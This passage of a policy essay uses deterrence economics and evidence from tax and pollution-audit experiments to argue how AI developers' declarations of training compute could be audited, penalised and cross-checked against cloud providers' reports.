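Becker defines the chance in this formula as the share of offences that end in a conviction, which is lower than the chance that an inspector notices something wrong. Suppose an authority detects half of all false declarations, can prove 60% of those, and is willing to punish half of those it can prove. The chance of punishment is then 15%. Proof and willingness to punish matter a great deal when the offender is a large company with good lawyers.

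Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by falsely declaring a total just below the threshold, because it would avoid paying for tests and delaying its release. The table shows how likely punishment must be before an honest declaration costs the developer less than a false one.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Not enough even at 100% |
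| Customs-style penalty for fraud on an $84 million run | $84 million | 24% |
| FRONTIER Act, 100 days of violation | $100 million | 20% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.3% |

The EU fine is a maximum, and if the Commission usually imposed a tenth of it, the chance of detection would have to rise to 13%. An order to withdraw the model might deter a developer more than any of these fines, because it would stop the income that the lie was meant to protect.

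Becker's model is often used to argue for high fines and few checks, because doubling the fine and halving the number of inspections leaves the expected penalty unchanged and saves money. But a start-up can't pay a fine larger than what it has. Becker also mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. He says none of the leading theories explained this. The argument for few checks also depends on checks being expensive, which they are for customs but need not be for compute.

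### What the model implies about self-reporting

A declaration gives the offender another option, which is to admit the facts. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), two Harvard economists extend the model to cover it. Someone who has done the regulated act can report it and pay a certain amount r, or stay silent and risk a penalty s with probability p. Reporting is the better choice if

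r ≤ p × s

For a developer above the threshold, r is the cost of the duties that follow from an honest declaration, which is $20 million in the example. Kaplow and Shavell prove that for any system of inspections without self-reporting, there is one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower cost. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to inspect people who have already confessed.

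This suggests that a compute authority should spend most of its effort on companies that declare a total below the threshold or file nothing. A developer that admits to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP has little reason to lie about the exact number. Laws that require audits only above the threshold do the opposite, at least for compute totals. Developers above the threshold still need checks on their safety tests, because declaring a total above it only starts their duties, whereas in the model a confession settles the matter.

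The same condition helps to set the discount for a developer that lied and later wants to correct its declaration. Under the customs-style penalties, a developer that confessed to fraud before being caught would pay a tenth of the maximum penalty, so confessing is worthwhile only if the developer thinks its chance of being punished otherwise is above 10%. If the authority rarely catches anyone, it has to offer a larger discount. For this reason, Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small.

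They also give two reasons why some people would report falsely even under a well-designed system. Some underestimate the risk, or know that their own circumstances make detection unlikely. Others do not realise that they have anything to report. A firm may not know, for example, that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Similarly, a developer might leave out its synthetic data because it misread the counting rule. Higher fines would do little to prevent that mistake, though they might lead the developer to hire someone to check what the rule requires.

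Errors by the auditors weaken deterrence in both directions. If audits clear a share q₀ of liars and wrongly accuse a share q₁ of honest declarants, the condition for lying becomes

gain > p × s × (1 − q₀ − q₁)

where p is now the chance of an audit. If auditors miss half of the liars and accuse a tenth of the honest companies, the penalty deters only 40% as much as it would with perfect audits. Accusing honest companies matters here because honesty protects them less. It is a reason to be careful with discrepancies that have an innocent explanation, such as recomputation.

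### How often to audit

Suppose that developers report every quarter, the authority audits 5% of the reports at random, and an audit finds half of the falsehoods. Each false report then has a 2.5% chance of detection. A developer that lies in every report files eight false ones in two years, so the chance of catching it within that time is

1 − (1 − 0.025)^8 ≈ 18%

A developer that needs to lie about only one run, in one report, has just a 2.5% chance of being penalized. With an $84 million penalty, the expected cost of lying is $2.1 million, far below the $20 million gain.

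The calculation for eight reports assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the lie. But an audit may miss a lie because its method can't detect it. If the auditors examine only the logs of declared clusters, for example, they will miss a hidden cluster every time. The table compares the two situations over two years.

| Share of reports audited | Each audit has a fresh 50% chance | Half of liars use a method no audit detects |
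|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 17% |
| 25% | 66% | 45% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | More than 99% | 50% |

When audits are rare, it hardly matters which column is right. Above an audit rate of about 25%, more audits of the same kind bring little benefit if those making false declarations have found something the audits miss. In that case, the authority would do better to vary its methods, for example by comparing invoices one quarter and interviewing engineers the next.

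### The advantage of having few declarants

Customs has to sample because it receives millions of declarations. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. Even if a compute law had 30 declarants reporting quarterly, the authority would receive only 120 reports a year. If two inspectors spent a week on each, the work would take 1,200 inspector-days a year, enough to occupy about six full-time inspectors. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million a year, less than 2% of the cost of a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. The authority would therefore have little reason to accept the 5% audit rate in the example.

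Enforcement of the chemical rules was very different, with an estimated one inspection for about every 3,600 firms in 2008. At that rate, a compute authority with 30 declarants would carry out one inspection every 120 years.

But the authority can only examine the reports it receives. A company that trained a large model and filed nothing isn't among the 30, so the authority has to search for it among everyone with enough chips. That group is larger, and nobody has published a reliable count of it. Any inspectors freed up by having few declarants should probably work on this search.

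Having so few declarants also makes each one more powerful. A customs officer who seizes a container of flooring doesn't have to consider the national economy, but an official who wants to withdraw a leading AI model may face objections from the government and from millions of users. The same few inspectors would also meet the same few companies every quarter, and some inspectors would hope to work for them. The authority could rotate inspectors and publish the number of audits and corrections, so that outsiders would notice if it stopped finding problems. Even with these measures, an authority that examines every declaration may be very unlikely to punish a company the government regards as strategically important.

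### Developer, cloud provider or both

Income tax provides the best evidence on the value of a second declarant. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

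The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to find. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. The most likely explanation is that Danes are mostly unable to cheat rather than unwilling.

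The experiment randomised the audits and letters, not the third-party reports. People who want to evade tax may choose work that nobody else reports, so part of the difference between the two kinds of income could reflect who earns them, though probably not all of it. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2012) describes the same pattern, saying it is well known in research on tax law that enforcement is excellent where third parties report and weak where they don't.

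The chip-hours on a cloud invoice are like a salary reported by an employer. The developer alone reports the utilisation, the number format and the division between training and other work, as a self-employed plumber reports his own income. The Danish results suggest that once providers report chip-hours, developers will rarely lie about them, and any cheating will involve the other inputs. The results also suggest concentrating audits on developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta. They have no outside provider to contradict them, so the threat of an audit should do more to change their declarations than those of a company that rents all its chips.

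A cloud provider might not be as reliable a witness as a Danish employer. An employer and a worker could agree to hide part of a salary and share the tax they saved. The journal version of the tax model, *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016), explains that such deals fail in large firms with accurate business records because any of the many employees can reveal the evasion.

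AI developers and cloud providers have many employees and detailed records, which is encouraging. But in the tax model every worker knows about the evasion, whereas an engineer at an AI developer may never see the figure the company sent to the government. If each person who knows about a false declaration has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will report it is 95% when 300 people know, but only about 5% when five do. The law could therefore require the company to show the declaration to everyone who worked on the run, which would cost almost nothing.

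The law should require both the developer and the provider to make declarations, but about different facts. The developer should declare the total, because only it has all the inputs. The provider should declare the type and number of chips and the hours it billed. If the provider alone had to declare the total, it would have to guess or copy the developer's answer, and the authority would have two versions of the same claim. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already give private companies this sort of task. Airlines, for example, must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some passengers board.

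### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An authority that doesn't want to employ its own inspectors can require developers to hire outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord both take this approach. The Indian state of Gujarat has used it to check pollution since 1996, and the results were poor until researchers changed who paid the auditors.

In Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors had presumably skipped some measurements.

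Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
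- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more than the least accurate.

To check how truthful audits were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat measurements at some of the factories that had kept it. In 29% of the audits there, the auditor had falsely reported emissions within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked odd. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

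This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives caused the false reports. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If factories chose their own auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still attract business.

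The factories in the study were small or medium-sized, with capital of less than about $2 million, and the regulator oversaw roughly 20,000 plants. AI developers are much richer, and the auditors they hire may have an international reputation to protect. But few firms can audit a large training run, and one developer could provide a large part of such a firm's income. That would give the auditor more reason to please its client than an auditor in Gujarat had, where each team could serve up to 15 factories. It seems safest to assume that AI auditors would face the same conflict of interest, but not that the 29% figure would apply to them.

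The remedy would be easier to apply to compute than to emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but a second auditor who examines the same training logs should get the same total. With 30 developers, repeating 20% of the audits would mean six repeat audits a year. The authority could collect a fee from every developer, assign auditors at random and pay them from those fees.

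Better auditors did not solve the problem of missing reports, however. In each year of the experiment, between 64% and 74% of the factories in each group submitted an audit, and the new system did not clearly raise the share. Some factories had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. Others risked the legal penalty of closure and the loss of water and electricity, which is about as severe as a penalty on a factory can be. A developer could likewise avoid reporting by claiming to be below a compute threshold, and reforming the audits would not prevent this.

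### Before, during or after training

If a developer declares a training run before it starts, the authority or the cloud provider can still stop it, but the compute figure is only an estimate. An auditor can check a declaration made after training against the logs, but by then the developer may already be selling the model.

A law could require declarations both before and after training, because a second filing takes little extra work. The developer could send an estimate when it reserves the chips and the final total within a month of finishing. It would send an update during training only if the expected total crossed the threshold or changed by more than 30%, the margin that the EU guidelines allow. If a run was expected to use 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP but used 1.1 × 10^25, the filings would show when and why the total grew. The first filing would also make lying riskier, because the developer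 would have to commit to a figure before it knew what evidence its provider and its own engineers could later produce.

The law would also need to require developers to keep their logs. Five years, the retention period for customs records, would be long enough for an investigation as slow as those in the chip trade.

### A figure or a certificate, and from whom

A certificate makes someone responsible, but an auditor who suspects a lie has no figure to recalculate. If the developer must declare a total, such as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor can ask for the number of tokens, parameters and chip-hours and check whether the figures agree.

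A figure is also more useful than a certificate because it can be compared from year to year. If a developer's largest run was 4 × 10^25 FLOP last year and it has tripled its chips since, a total of 4.1 × 10^25 this year would be a reason to ask questions. Certificates would not reveal this, because they would read "below the threshold" in both years.

The main argument for requiring declarations only from developers above the threshold is that it spares everyone else from having to declare. But it also leaves the authority with no information about the companies with the most reason to lie, those slightly above the threshold that claim to be slightly below it. The false readings in Gujarat clustered just under the legal limit, and false compute totals would probably do the same. The authority therefore needs figures from companies on both sides of the threshold, and the chip-hour test suggested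 earlier for certifications would cover both groups.

Legislators could also reduce the gain from lying by making duties increase gradually with compute. If duties costing $20 million all begin at 10^26 FLOP, a developer at 1.05 × 10^26 saves the whole $20 million by leaving out 5% of its compute. If the cost instead rose steadily from zero at 5 × 10^25 FLOP to $20 million at 1.5 × 10^26, leaving out the same amount would save only about $1 million. Even the weak penalties in the table might then be enough to deter lying. Some duties can't increase gradually, such as the basic requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but the number of tests, the depth of the audit and the length of the report can. The law would, however, be more complicated and apply to more companies.

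### When the evidence is missing

Under a default that favours the developer, a run counts as below the threshold until the authority proves otherwise. This is the usual position in criminal law, and it protects companies from officials who guess. For compute, it also rewards a developer for losing its logs, because in the deterrence model a developer that destroys the evidence keeps the $20 million with almost no chance of punishment.

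Unfavourable defaults, like those for embedded carbon and for data centres that don't describe their customers, remove that gain. They also have the advantage of applying automatically, whereas many factories in Gujarat evidently didn't expect to suffer the severe penalties there.

An unfavourable default will sometimes be wrong. A small developer that lost its records in a storage failure would have to meet duties designed for a much larger model. Too many mistakes like this would weaken deterrence, since companies would see that honesty did not protect them. The authority could make fewer mistakes by giving the developer 60 days to produce other evidence, such as its provider's invoices or a saved copy of the model that an inspector could use to re-run part of the training. It should reserve fines and criminal charges for cases in which it can prove that the developer lied, and use the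 default only to decide which safety duties apply.

The duty on cloud providers and chip sellers to report hardware should begin no later than the duty on developers to declare what they did with it, because any default needs a chip count that the developer doesn't control.
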